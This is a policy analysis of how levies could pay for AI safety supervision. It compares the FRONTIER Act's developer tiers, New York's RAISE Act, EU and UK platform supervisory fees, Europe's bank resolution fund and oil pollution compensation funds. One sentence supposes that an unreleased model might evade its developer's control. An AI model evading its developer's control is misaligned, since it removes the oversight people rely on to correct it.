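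Obernolte and Trahan had begun with a simpler test. Their discussion draft of June 2026 put its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. The July bill replaced that single revenue line with these tiers:

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
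|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Developers in the lowest tier must publish basic information about each model they release and report critical incidents. Large developers must also write a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee. The bill also requires very large developers to undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, which must report at least every six months.

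The revenue figures are three-year totals, so the $50 million threshold averages about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of New York's $500 million, and the $5 billion threshold averages about $1.7 billion a year. The Commerce Department would apply the tests on the first day of each month, looking back over the previous 36 months. A laboratory whose revenue grew quickly would therefore enter a higher tier sooner than under a calendar-year test, and one exceptional year would keep affecting its status for some time.

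Development spending covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company records the money as an expense or as an investment. This makes it harder for a company to change tiers by reclassifying its spending. But the definition leaves room for argument over shared costs. If a company uses a data centre both to train models and to answer customers' questions, it is unclear how much of the centre's cost counts as development.

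A developer must pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory that has spent $4 billion and sold nothing stays in the lowest tier and owes no fee. This gap is much narrower than in a revenue-only test, because a laboratory needs only modest sales to become "large". The gap would close if a frontier developer counted as large with either more than $50 million in revenue or at least $1 billion in spending.

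The lower revenue line also misses some companies that New York charges. For example, a software company with $1.2 billion in annual revenue that spent only $300 million on AI over three years, including one run just above 10^26 FLOP, would owe a share in New York but no federal fee.

The federal bill's definition of an affiliate may contain a further gap. New York's law covers control "directly or indirectly", while the federal bill refers to control through an intermediary. Read literally, the bill might not count a parent company that owns a laboratory directly as the laboratory's affiliate. The laboratory could then have no revenue under the test, even if its parent were one of the richest companies in the world. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could cost a levy a lot of money.

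The federal fee is also narrower than New York's charge. It has to cover only the cost of registration, mostly collecting companies' names, addresses, owners and contacts, and publishing a list. It would not pay for writing safety rules, licensing verification organisations or reviewing incident reports, which Congress would have to fund separately. The June discussion draft had included $300 million over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

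Most of the developers' money would go directly to auditors and verification organisations. Each company would pay for its own examination, so a developer with complicated systems would not shift that cost to its competitors. But auditors who depend on the companies they examine may hesitate to criticise them. The bill forbids large developers from tying payment for an audit to its result, and it bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. A levy could go further by letting a public body choose and pay the auditor.

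The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. It would have to review them at least every two years, considering factors such as inflation and better algorithms. Inflation is a reason to raise a revenue threshold. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, which can be a reason to lower a compute threshold, but that would require a new Act of Congress.

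### Three firms under each rule

Three hypothetical firms differ in revenue, AI spending and training compute. An incumbent has $200 billion in annual revenue, has spent $60 billion on AI development over three years, and has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. A laboratory with no revenue and no controlling owner has spent $4 billion of its investors' money and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It offers the model as a free preview in Europe and the United States. A retailer with $80 billion in annual revenue has spent $50 million on AI and trained one language model, with 10^24 FLOP, to answer its customers.

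The table includes three invented rules for comparison. "Basic duties" means incident reporting and a short public report on each new model.

| Rule | Incumbent | Laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge above $500 million revenue (invented) | Pays | Exempt | Pays |
| Charge above 10^26 FLOP (invented) | Pays | Pays | Exempt |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties, no charge | Systemic-risk duties, no charge | No systemic-risk duties |
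| SB 53 | Full duties, no charge | Basic duties, no charge | No duties |
| RAISE Act | Full duties and a share of costs | Basic duties, no charge | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Highest tier and a fee | Basic duties, no fee | No duties |
| Charge above 10^26 FLOP if revenue exceeds $50 million or spending reaches $1 billion (invented) | Pays | Pays | Exempt |

A revenue test alone has the same fault as the receipts test in the Sanders bill, because it charges the retailer and exempts the laboratory. Adding a compute test exempts the retailer but leaves the laboratory exempt too, because a second requirement can only reduce the number of companies that pay. The last rule in the table charges the laboratory and still exempts the retailer, but a compute test by itself does the same and is simpler. The extra revenue-or-spending test is useful only if lawmakers want to exempt a developer that crosses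 the compute threshold on a much smaller budget.

If the laboratory never released its model, its only remaining basic duty would be to report incidents, because in New York and under the FRONTIER Act the public report is due when a developer releases a model. An unreleased model can still be stolen or evade its developer's control, which is another reason for a levy to cover unreleased models.

The result could also change if the retailer, instead of training its own model, downloaded an open model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 10^22. New York includes the "original training run" in the total, but it is not entirely clear whether this applies when another company carried out that run. If it does, the retailer would become a large frontier developer and owe a share of DIGIT's costs, although it added only 0.002% to the training compute. The National Law Review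 advises companies that fine-tune models to check their position carefully. The Commission's guidelines for the EU Act are clearer, because a company generally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A levy could avoid this problem by charging each company for the compute it used itself.

### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 1, 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers at the midterm elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico, Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may advance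 it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. DFS can charge only for administering duties under the RAISE Act, so without those duties it would have almost no costs to recover. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, which might leave much of New York's system in place.

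The July bill doesn't mention taxes in its list of restricted subjects or its exceptions. A state could perhaps still tax training compute, provided it collected the compute figures for tax purposes and not as a disclosure about catastrophic risk. The original discussion draft was broader. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, which would have made a levy on training much harder to defend.

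## Fees that pay for platform supervision in the EU and the UK

New York has not yet said how it will divide its costs among AI developers. The European Union decided in 2023 how to divide the cost of supervising online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on illegal and harmful content, the European Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines, and Article 43 requires those companies to pay for the supervision.

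In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI will therefore soon be subject to a supervisory fee whose rules treat profitable and loss-making companies very differently.

### From a budget to a bill

The fee applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). This is a cliff threshold, but it shifts little cost onto the companies above it because national authorities supervise most smaller platforms, so the exempt services create little work for the Commission.

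The detailed method is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023). Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year, including staff, studies, software and outside experts. It then divides the total among the designated services with two coefficients. The first, U, depends on the number of users. It is 1 for a service with 45 to 54.9 million monthly users and rises by 0.2 for every further 10 million. The second, T, is the fraction of the year during which the service was subject to the rules. If B is the budget, a service's share before any cap is

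B × (U × T) / (sum of U × T for all designated services)

A service with 100 million users has a U of 2 and so pays twice as much as one with 50 million. A company with several designated services pays the sum of their shares.

The Act caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income in the preceding financial year, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If a provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the Commission uses the whole group's profit. A provider can therefore be charged €1 million only if that profit is at least €2 billion, and a company that made a loss owes nothing.

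The Commission still has to collect its full budget, so it divides any amount above a provider's cap among the providers still below theirs, again in proportion to U × T. If that pushes another provider up to its cap, the Commission repeats the calculation until nothing is left over.

Suppose the budget is €20 million and three companies, A, B and C, each run one service for the full year. A's group made a profit of €60 billion, B's made €14 billion, and C made a loss.

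| Company | Monthly EU users | U | First share | Cap | After dividing C's share | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 million | 5 | €10m | €30m | €12.5m | €13m |
| B | 150 million | 3 | €6m | €7m | €7.5m | €7m |
| C | 100 million | 2 | €4m | €0 | €0 | €0 |

A and B have to cover C's €4 million in the ratio five to three. This puts B €0.5 million over its cap, so A has to pay that amount too. A ends up paying 30% more than its share based on user numbers, although neither its service nor the cost of supervising it has changed.

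Some of the administrative rules would suit a compute levy. A company that doesn't submit its accounts loses the benefit of the cap, because the Commission presumes that its fee hasn't reached the limit. If a designation decision names several companies, each is liable for the whole fee. Providers receive a provisional bill by the end of September and have two weeks to comment. They receive the final decision by the end of November and must pay by the end of December.

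The Commission corrects errors in its cost forecasts in later years. It charged €58.2 million in 2024 for its work in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The surplus of €15.7 million lowers the estimate for 2027. Companies that overpaid get no refund, so the surplus benefits whichever companies pay in the year of the correction. This hardly matters when the group of payers is stable, but if only a handful of AI developers paid a levy, one could overpay heavily and leave before the credit arrived.

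The 2025 spending also included €1 million for the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre that gives technical and scientific support to investigations. A supervisory fee can therefore pay for some research, as long as the supervisor needs it for its own work. The Commission used the ordinary EU budget to pay for another €3.6 million of DSA work, including general policy guidance and support for enforcement against smaller platforms.

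### Who pays when a large company makes a loss

The cap affected how much companies paid in the first year, when the Commission needed €45.2 million. According to preliminary figures in Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023), X and Amazon would pay nothing, while Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, would pay about €31 million between them, or 69% of the total. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* put Google's share at €22 million. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed to Bloomberg that it would pay nothing.

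The Commission justifies the cap on the grounds that a fee shouldn't exceed a company's economic capacity. Amazon hardly needed that protection in 2022, when it had revenue of $514 billion and a bill of several million euros would have made no visible difference to its accounts. The exemption can also end quickly. Amazon returned to profit in 2023 and is now contesting the fee decision it received in 2025.

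Meta complained that companies with losses pay nothing "even if they have a large user base or represent a greater regulatory burden" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). The complaint is sound, although Meta had money at stake. X was in open dispute with regulators over its content moderation at the time, while the profitable platforms were paying for the supervision. When the rules were still in draft, CCIA (2023), the trade association of large technology companies, asked the Commission to drop the redistribution of excused amounts to other platforms. The EU budget would then have had to cover those amounts, or the Commission would have had less to spend.

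The problem would be much worse for a levy on training compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both run large losses while they grew. Suppose a public body has to recover $50 million from three developers in proportion to their training compute, and copies the EU's cap and redistribution rule. One developer belongs to a technology group with a profit of $80 billion, and the other two make losses.

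| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Share by compute | With the EU's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology group | 3 × 10^26 | $15m | $40m |
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $25m | $0 |
| New laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $10m | $0 |
| Total | 10^27 | $50m | $40m |

The group did 30% of the training but pays the entire amount collected. The public body is still $10 million short because the group has reached its cap and nobody is left to pay the rest. Under the EU rule, the Commission must keep redistributing until no residual amount remains, which works only while someone below the cap can pay more. With fees capped at 0.05% of profits, raising $1 billion a year for safety research would require combined profits of at least $2 trillion.

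The cap would also give the largest discount to companies that spend the most on training relative to their earnings, because training costs reduce profit, at least where a company records them as an expense in the same year. Take a laboratory that would earn $12 billion before paying for training. If it spends $4 billion on training, its profit is $8 billion and its levy cannot exceed $4 million. If it spends the full $12 billion, it has no profit and owes nothing. The saving is far too small to cause the extra training, but a cap based on profit doesn't suit a levy meant to rise with training compute.

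The existing rule will soon apply to an AI developer, OpenAI. The company declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That would give the service a U of 3.2 if the steps in the Commission's scale continue evenly. PPC Land says that the strictest duties apply from the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027. On the earlier date, ChatGPT could count towards the 2026 fee for a day or so, which would add almost nothing to OpenAI's bill. On either date, the first substantial bill would come at the end of 2027. The cap on that bill depends on OpenAI's profit for 2026, so if the company reports a loss, other providers will pay for the supervision of ChatGPT.

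### The Meta and TikTok judgments

Meta and TikTok both sued over their fees for 2023. On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the EU court that hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, annulled the decisions that set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025), the court did so in both cases because the Commission had put an essential part of the calculation in the wrong kind of legal act.

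The dispute was about how to count users. The companies used different methods, and some kept their figures confidential, so the Commission took estimates from two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It applied one method to every service and attached a description of that method to each fee decision. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own reported figures.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted the common method and the outside data but objected to the Commission explaining the method in an annex. The DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed fee method in a delegated act, a type of regulation on which it must consult experts from the member states and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The existing regulation listed possible sources for the user numbers but didn't explain how to calculate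 them. By leaving that explanation to an annex, the Commission had avoided scrutiny by the experts, the Parliament and the Council. The Commission argued that a detailed regulation might need updating every year, but the court did not think it had shown that the method was too detailed to include.

TikTok had also challenged the Commission's rules on the profit cap, the redistribution of unpaid amounts and the estimation of staff costs. The court didn't rule on these challenges because it had already annulled the decision on the first ground. The judgment therefore leaves open whether it is lawful to make profitable companies pay for unprofitable ones.

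Neither company got its money back immediately. The General Court found no error in the obligation to pay, and it worried that immediate refunds would leave the Commission unable to do its supervisory work. It therefore kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission corrects the problem, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final.

That period had not begun by the spring of 2026, because the Commission appealed. It appealed the Meta case to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for the TikTok appeal. Both appeals were still pending when the Commission reported on the fee at the end of March 2026. By then there were eleven cases in all. Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon,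 Zalando and Stripchat, a pornography site that had lost its designation during the year, were each contesting their 2025 fees.

The Commission has kept collecting the fee during the litigation. It charged €54.8 million in 2025 to cover its costs in 2026, and every provider paid by the deadline. A levy can evidently keep raising money through years of lawsuits if payers must pay before their challenges are decided. But whoever drafts a compute levy should put the method for counting FLOP in the instrument that the statute requires, because an agency that improvises the method in each bill risks the same challenge.

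The judges also observed that the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. A cost-recovery levy on compute would work the same way. If an authority overestimated every developer's compute by 30%, no bill would change. But if two developers each used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the authority overestimated only one developer's compute by 30%, that developer would pay $5.65 million of a $10 million budget and the other $4.35 million. Using the same method for every developer reduces the risk of uneven errors, even if the method is imperfect.

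### Ofcom's two revenue tests

The UK also makes large online companies pay for their regulator, but it bases the charge on revenue instead of users and profit. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, recovers the cost of its online safety work from providers with at least £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue. Qualifying revenue comes from the parts of a service that the Act regulates, such as a social network or search engine, wherever the users are. Providers with less than £10 million of such revenue from the UK are exempt. The first charging year is 2026–27.

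A company that makes a loss still pays. At an assumed rate of 0.02%, a social network with £10 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £2 million however much it spent on training or anything else. Other payers therefore don't have to cover its share, as they do under the EU's cap. The drawback is that a company in financial trouble gets no relief, though a fee of 0.02% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether it survives.

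The £250 million test protects small and medium-sized providers. Ofcom regulates services of every size, including small forums that can be dangerous, so here the larger companies do pay for the supervision of exempt providers. As in New York, the jump in the fee at the threshold is tolerable because the fee is small, about £50,000 at the same assumed rate.

The domestic test instead exempts companies that have large businesses elsewhere but sell little in the UK, so that they have less reason to withdraw from the country. A company with worldwide revenue of £5 billion pays nothing if its UK revenue is £9.9 million, but would owe £1 million, about a tenth of its UK revenue, if that revenue were £10.1 million. The jump is this large because UK revenue is used only to determine whether the company pays, and the fee is calculated from worldwide revenue. An allowance would remove this jump only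 if both the allowance and the fee were based on UK revenue.

A charge on revenue from AI services would divide the $50 million budget among the three AI developers above more sensibly than the EU's cap. If the technology group earns $15 billion from AI and the established laboratory earns $20 billion, they would pay $21.4 million and $28.6 million. Someone would have to decide how much of the group's revenue comes from AI, which is difficult when a company sells a chatbot as part of an office software package. The new laboratory would still pay nothing, because it has no customers.

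A domestic revenue test would also work badly if many countries adopted it separately. A developer that earned £9 million in each of 50 countries would have £450 million of revenue and be exempt in all of them. This gap is tolerable for one regulator recovering its own costs, since the developer earns little in its market. It is harder to defend in a levy for safety research, because the risk from a model doesn't depend on how its sales are divided between countries.

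## Europe's bank resolution fund and the gradual pooling of national money

The Single Resolution Fund is a reserve for dealing with failing banks in the 21 countries of the EU's banking union, which have a common system of bank supervision. Unlike the EU and UK platform fees, which each pay for one regulator, the fund raised the question of how to divide money between countries. Governments at first kept their banks' contributions in separate national compartments, then merged them over eight years. Unusually, small payers owe the fund a flat sum instead of being exempt.

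### What the fund is for

When a bank is about to fail, a public authority can take control of it and sell, restructure or wind down its business while customers keep access to their accounts, a process called resolution. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency in Brussels, is the central resolution authority in the banking union. The SRB can use the fund to guarantee a failing bank's debts, lend it money, buy its assets or support a temporary "bridge" bank that takes over its business.

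The Single Resolution Board's *Final Annual Accounts* (2026) explain that the fund must not absorb a bank's losses directly or give it new capital. It may do so only when the authorities spare some creditors from losses. Even then, shareholders and other creditors must first absorb losses of at least 8% of the bank's combined liabilities and capital, and the fund can normally contribute no more than 5% of that total. If the total were €100 billion, private investors would bear at least €8 billion before the fund could contribute up to €5 billion.

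The law sets the fund's target at 1% or more of covered deposits, so the target rises as these deposits grow. Covered deposits are the savings that national guarantee schemes protect, generally up to €100,000 per customer at each bank. When governments signed the agreement on the fund in 2014, they expected it to reach about €55 billion, according to the Croatian Foreign Ministry. By the end of 2023, it needed roughly 40% more than that to meet its target. Elke König, who then chaired the SRB, said in 2021 that the early estimate "was never a target", Agence Europe reported. She was right that the law didn't set that amount, but a bank that had planned for its share of €55 billion still had to pay more.

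The authority starts from a total and divides it among the payers, as with a cost-recovery levy. But this total is a reserve, so collection can stop once the fund is full. A fund that paid for safety research every year would need a continuing income.

### Flat sums and risk-adjusted shares

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2015) bases each bank's contribution on its size, measured as total liabilities minus its own capital and covered deposits. The fund's target depends on covered deposits, so a bank that relies mainly on small savers raises the target but pays relatively little of it.

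A bank whose remaining liabilities are no more than €300 million, and whose total assets are below €1 billion, pays a flat sum each year:

| Liabilities after deductions | Flat sum | Flat sum as a share of liabilities at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €50m | €1,000 | 0.002% |
| Over €50m, up to €100m | €2,000 | 0.002% |
| Over €100m, up to €150m | €7,000 | 0.005% |
| Over €150m, up to €200m | €15,000 | 0.008% |
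| Over €200m, up to €250m | €26,000 | 0.010% |
| Over €250m, up to €300m | €50,000 | 0.017% |

The authority subtracts these flat sums from the amount it needs for the year and divides the rest, T, among the larger banks. If B is a bank's liabilities after deductions and R is its risk multiplier, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.5, the bank pays

T × (B × R) / (sum of B × R for all the larger banks)

Suppose T is €10 billion and the sum is €20 trillion, so larger banks pay 0.05% of B × R. A local savings bank with €700 million of assets and €120 million of liabilities after deductions pays €7,000. Under the formula, with a multiplier of 1, it would pay €60,000. A large bank with €400 billion of liabilities after deductions and a multiplier of 1.2 pays €240 million. Relative to these liabilities, the large bank pays about ten times as much as the small one.

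The flat sums raise very little of the total. Even if all 2,777 institutions that paid in 2023 had paid the highest flat sum, they would have contributed only €139 million of the €11.3 billion raised that year. But the flat sums ensure that every bank pays something, without a full risk calculation for each small one.

A small bank can pay a basic amount calculated from its size if that is less than the flat sum. The authority can also apply the full formula to a small bank whose risk is out of proportion to its size. A similar override in a compute levy could cover developers of dangerous narrow models.

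A bank's bill jumps when its liabilities exceed the limit for paying a flat sum. At the assumed 0.05% and a multiplier of 1, the bill would triple from €50,000 to €150,000 as liabilities passed €300 million. While the fund was building up, countries could reduce this jump for banks with total assets of up to €3 billion by letting them pay €50,000 for the first €300 million of liabilities and the formula rate on the rest. A bank with €310 million of liabilities would then owe €55,000 instead of €155,000. This moved the jump to banks that could bear it more easily. If a bank had €1 billion of liabilities after deductions, its bill would rise from €400,000 to €500,000 as its assets passed €3 billion, an increase of only 25%.

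### How the risk multiplier works

The Commission's regulation groups risk measures under four headings. Half the weight goes to risk exposure, which includes how much capital a bank has to absorb losses. The stability of the bank's funding counts for 20% and its importance to the financial system for 10%. The remaining 20% covers factors such as complexity, trading activity and past public support.

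For most measures, the authority ranks the banks and sorts them into groups of equal size. It combines each bank's results into a single score, then rescales the scores so that the safest bank gets a multiplier of 0.8 and the riskiest gets 1.5. The riskiest bank therefore pays almost twice as much as the safest would for the same liabilities.

A bank's multiplier depends on how it compares with other banks. If every bank became safer to the same degree, no bank's multiplier would fall, and a bank that improved more slowly than its competitors could pay more. Relative scoring is tolerable with thousands of payers, but in a levy on three AI developers it would give one of them the highest multiplier however careful all three were, unless their scores were identical. A levy with so few payers would need to base discounts on fixed safety standards.

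Risk measures can also go out of date. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2026) deletes a measure that compared a bank's capital and loss-absorbing debt with the legal minimum. Later banking laws tailored this minimum to each bank's resolution plan and left some banks with no minimum at all, so not all banks could supply comparable figures. The measure changed contributions by only 1% to 3% on average, so the Commission decided that repairing it would not justify the extra reporting.

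### Eight years of national compartments

National authorities collected the money from their own banks and passed it to the fund, which credited it to each country's compartment. EU law required them to collect the money, but the duty to transfer and pool it came from a separate treaty, the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on the transfer and mutualisation of contributions* (2014). Every EU member except the UK and Sweden signed the treaty in May 2014. The Irish Treaty Series' *Agreement on the Transfer and Mutualisation of Contributions* (2016) records that it entered into force on 1 January 2016. It applied to countries in the banking union.

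If a bank failed during the eight-year transition, the SRB would draw on money in this order:

1. A set percentage of the compartment of the bank's home country.
2. A set percentage of every other country's compartment, and the same percentage of what was left in the home compartment.
3. Whatever remained in the home compartment.
4. Extra contributions from the home country's banks.

Each year the first percentage fell and the second rose. The last column of the table applies them to a bank failure that costs the fund €1 billion. To isolate the effect of the percentages, it assumes that the home compartment always holds €1 billion and the others hold €19 billion in total. It also assumes that in the second step each compartment pays in proportion to the money it has available.

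| Year | Home compartment, first step | All compartments, second step | Home compartment's part of a €1bn cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100% | 40% | €1,000m |
| 2017 | 60% | 60% | €608m |
| 2018 | 40% | 66⅔% | €418m |
| 2019 | 33⅓% | 73⅓% | €356m |
| 2020 | 26⅔% | 80% | €294m |
| 2021 | 20% | 86⅔% | €232m |
| 2022 | 13⅓% | 93⅓% | €171m |
| 2023 | 6⅔% | 100% | €110m |

After the merger, the country in this example would bear only its 5% share of the fund, or €50 million. The agreement also spread the later yearly changes over four quarters, which avoided a sudden shift each January.

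Countries pooled the largest percentages early, when the fund held little money. If it had filled evenly to €80 billion, the second step would have covered about €4 billion at the end of the first year and €12 billion at the end of the second. Governments could therefore accept a large percentage at the start without risking much money.

For a bank with subsidiaries in several countries, the SRB would divide the cost of the first step according to how much each part of the group had paid into its national compartment. If the parent had paid €300 million in one country and a subsidiary €100 million in another, the first country's compartment would bear three-quarters of the cost. A country that thought this split badly misrepresented the risks could ask the SRB to consider other criteria, and the SRB would have to explain any refusal publicly.

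If extra contributions from banks might arrive too late in a crisis, the SRB could borrow, or temporarily transfer up to half of the money not yet pooled in other countries' compartments. The home country's banks would have to repay this money with interest. The other countries had four days to object, and only on limited grounds, such as needing the money soon for one of their own banks or lacking guarantees that they would get it back.

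### The terms of the bargain

Agence Europe's *Agreement on the transfer and mutualisation of contributions* reported during the negotiations that Germany had demanded the separate treaty and that the European Parliament was resisting it. Countries that worried about paying for other countries' banks gained several protections. The home compartment paid first, and the home country's banks had to provide more if the fund fell short. The bargain also included the rules on private losses, with their 8% and 5% limits, which the Council's text calls an "essential basis" for the countries' consent. If the EU later weakened those rules against a country's will, that country could argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally and take the dispute to the Court of Justice.

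Countries that wanted common cover got a fixed timetable in which each increase in pooling took effect without a new vote, so a government that changed its mind could not simply block the next step. These countries also got a fund that would build up faster than under an earlier plan. In that plan, described in *The Single Resolution Fund* (2014), a set of slides from the negotiations, each country's banks would have paid 10% of their target a year and reached it in ten years.

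If a country failed to transfer its contributions, its banks would lose access to the fund, while the other countries' obligations would continue. This is a strong sanction because the country may need the fund to rescue its banks. The same sanction would be weaker for a fund that pays for published safety research, because a country that stopped paying could still read the results.

A country that joined the banking union later had to contribute as much as if it had been a member from the start, although the fund would not pay for bank failures that began before then.

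After the merger, national compartments no longer protected each country's contributions, so the conditions for using the money became more important. Finance Finland's *Banking Union's Single Resolution Fund reached its target level* reports that Finnish banks had contributed more than €1.6 billion and calls for those conditions to remain strict. The industry group has an interest in strict conditions because its members might have to make new contributions to replace any money spent on a foreign bank.

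No large bank failure appears to have tested the order of payment before the compartments merged. The record therefore shows that governments can agree on a timetable and keep to it when the fund has few claims to meet. It is a much weaker guide to whether they would have kept to it if one country's banks had used up much of the money.

### What banks paid and why collection stopped

The fund held €78 billion at the end of 2023, including investment returns, and the compartments merged as planned. Over the last five years of the build-up, the SRB collected the following amounts:

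| Year | Contributions | Institutions that paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €7.0bn | 3,315 |
| 2020 | €9.3bn | 3,066 |
| 2021 | €10.4bn | 3,018 |
| 2022 | €13.6bn | 2,896 |
| 2023 | €11.3bn | 2,777 |

Some banks made part of their contributions as promises to pay, backed by cash as security. These promises totalled about €8.6 billion at the end of 2025. In November 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a bank leaving the system must pay what it promised before it gets the cash back. A compute levy that accepted promises of chip time would need a similar rule for developers that closed or moved abroad.

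The SRB has not called for contributions to the fund since 2023. At the end of 2025 the fund held about €81.6 billion, above its target of €78.4 billion. It earned more than €1.2 billion from interest and investments that year. The SRB checks the target annually and can start charging banks again if deposits grow faster than the fund or a bank failure uses up some of the money. Banks still pay separately for the SRB's running costs, about €120 million in 2025, so staff salaries don't depend on whether the fund is full.

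In February 2024 the SRB announced that the fund had reached its target, but Euronews' *Bank crisis fund is now full agency chief says* (2024) reported a senior official's warning that it might still be too small. For a bank with €1.5 trillion of liabilities, the 5% limit would allow a contribution of €75 billion, almost the whole fund.

Banks have also challenged how quickly the SRB collected the money. In dozens of cases, the General Court has held that the SRB should have charged no more than 12.5% of the estimated final target in a single year. The €13.6 billion it collected in 2022 was more than 17% of what the fund finally needed. But the SRB had collected only about 9% in 2019, and the target kept rising with deposits, so it had to catch up later to meet a fixed deadline. If a law combines a moving target, a deadline and a yearly limit, it may be impossible to meet all three.

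In accounts signed in June 2026, the Single Resolution Board reported that it had appealed to the Court of Justice and had set aside about €3.2 billion in case it lost. That is nearly the same amount as the fund's surplus over its target. The balance sheet suggests that the fund's total still includes this money. If so, repaying all of it would leave almost no surplus, and banks could soon have to contribute again.

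Errors in banks' own data cause smaller disputes. Four institutions submitted 13 corrections to their figures for 2016 to 2023, which will cost the fund about €45 million. The original rules set no time limit for corrections, and the Commission's 2026 amendment would introduce one of roughly four to five years. Developers will also find mistakes in old compute records, so a compute levy would need a deadline after which bills are final.

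### The UK's allowance

The UK's Bank Levy, which dates from 2011, uses an allowance instead of flat sums. The allowance is usually given as £20 billion of chargeable liabilities for each bank or banking group, and the levy applies only to the excess. At an assumed rate of 0.1%, a bank with £19 billion would owe nothing, one with £21 billion would owe £1 million, and one with £500 billion would owe £480 million. The allowance saves each of the two larger banks £20 million, which is 95% of what the first would otherwise pay and 4% of what the second would.

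This avoids the jump at €300 million in the European rules and exempts much larger banks. A bank with £5 billion of chargeable liabilities would pay nothing in the UK. At the 0.05% rate used above, the European formula would charge it £2.5 million, assuming its liabilities are the same under both definitions and its risk multiplier is 1. The European approach collects something from every bank, but the authority has to calculate far more bills than under the British one.

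The Bank Levy's revenue goes to the national budget, so the UK needed no target, compartments or agreement with other countries. The government can spend the money on hospitals or roads when no banks are failing. If a bank later fails, there is no reserve from the levy, so any public support has to come from that year's budget or from borrowing.

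## The oil pollution funds, where companies pay an international body directly

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund 1992, or 1992 Fund, is an intergovernmental body in London that compensates victims of tanker oil spills in its 123 member states. It directly bills companies that receive oil by sea, and it has never kept their money in national compartments. Europe's bank fund, by contrast, relied on national authorities to collect its money and took eight years to pool it.

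The shipowner pays first, usually regardless of fault, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. The treaty texts in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) set this limit at 4.51 million special drawing rights (SDR) for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton. The SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, was worth about £1.02 in December 2025, so the owner of a 25,000-ton tanker would normally owe at most £17.5 million. If a spill from that ship caused £60 million of damage, the 1992 Fund would pay the other £42.5 million. The two payments together cannot exceed SDR 203 million, or about £208 million. If claims exceed that, every victim receives the same percentage of their claim.

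The Fund also pays when an owner has neither insurance nor money, so oil companies bear the cost of other people's uninsured ships. According to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), several governments are deeply concerned about the growing "dark fleet" of tankers, many of which carry sanctioned oil. (IOPC Funds is the joint name of the 1992 Fund and the Supplementary Fund, which offers extra cover to 34 of the same countries.)

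### The line at 150,000 tonnes

A company or public body must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in one member country in a calendar year. In 2025 the Fund invoiced 261 contributors for just over £62 million.

The charge is a cost-recovery levy based on tonnage, and member governments set its budget each year. For March 2026 they approved £8 million for running costs and smaller claims, and £26.5 million for three large spills. The £8 million budget and each of the three spills have their own reference year for tonnage (IOPC Funds, 2025). A company that received the same tonnage in all four reference years owed about 2.36 pence per tonne.

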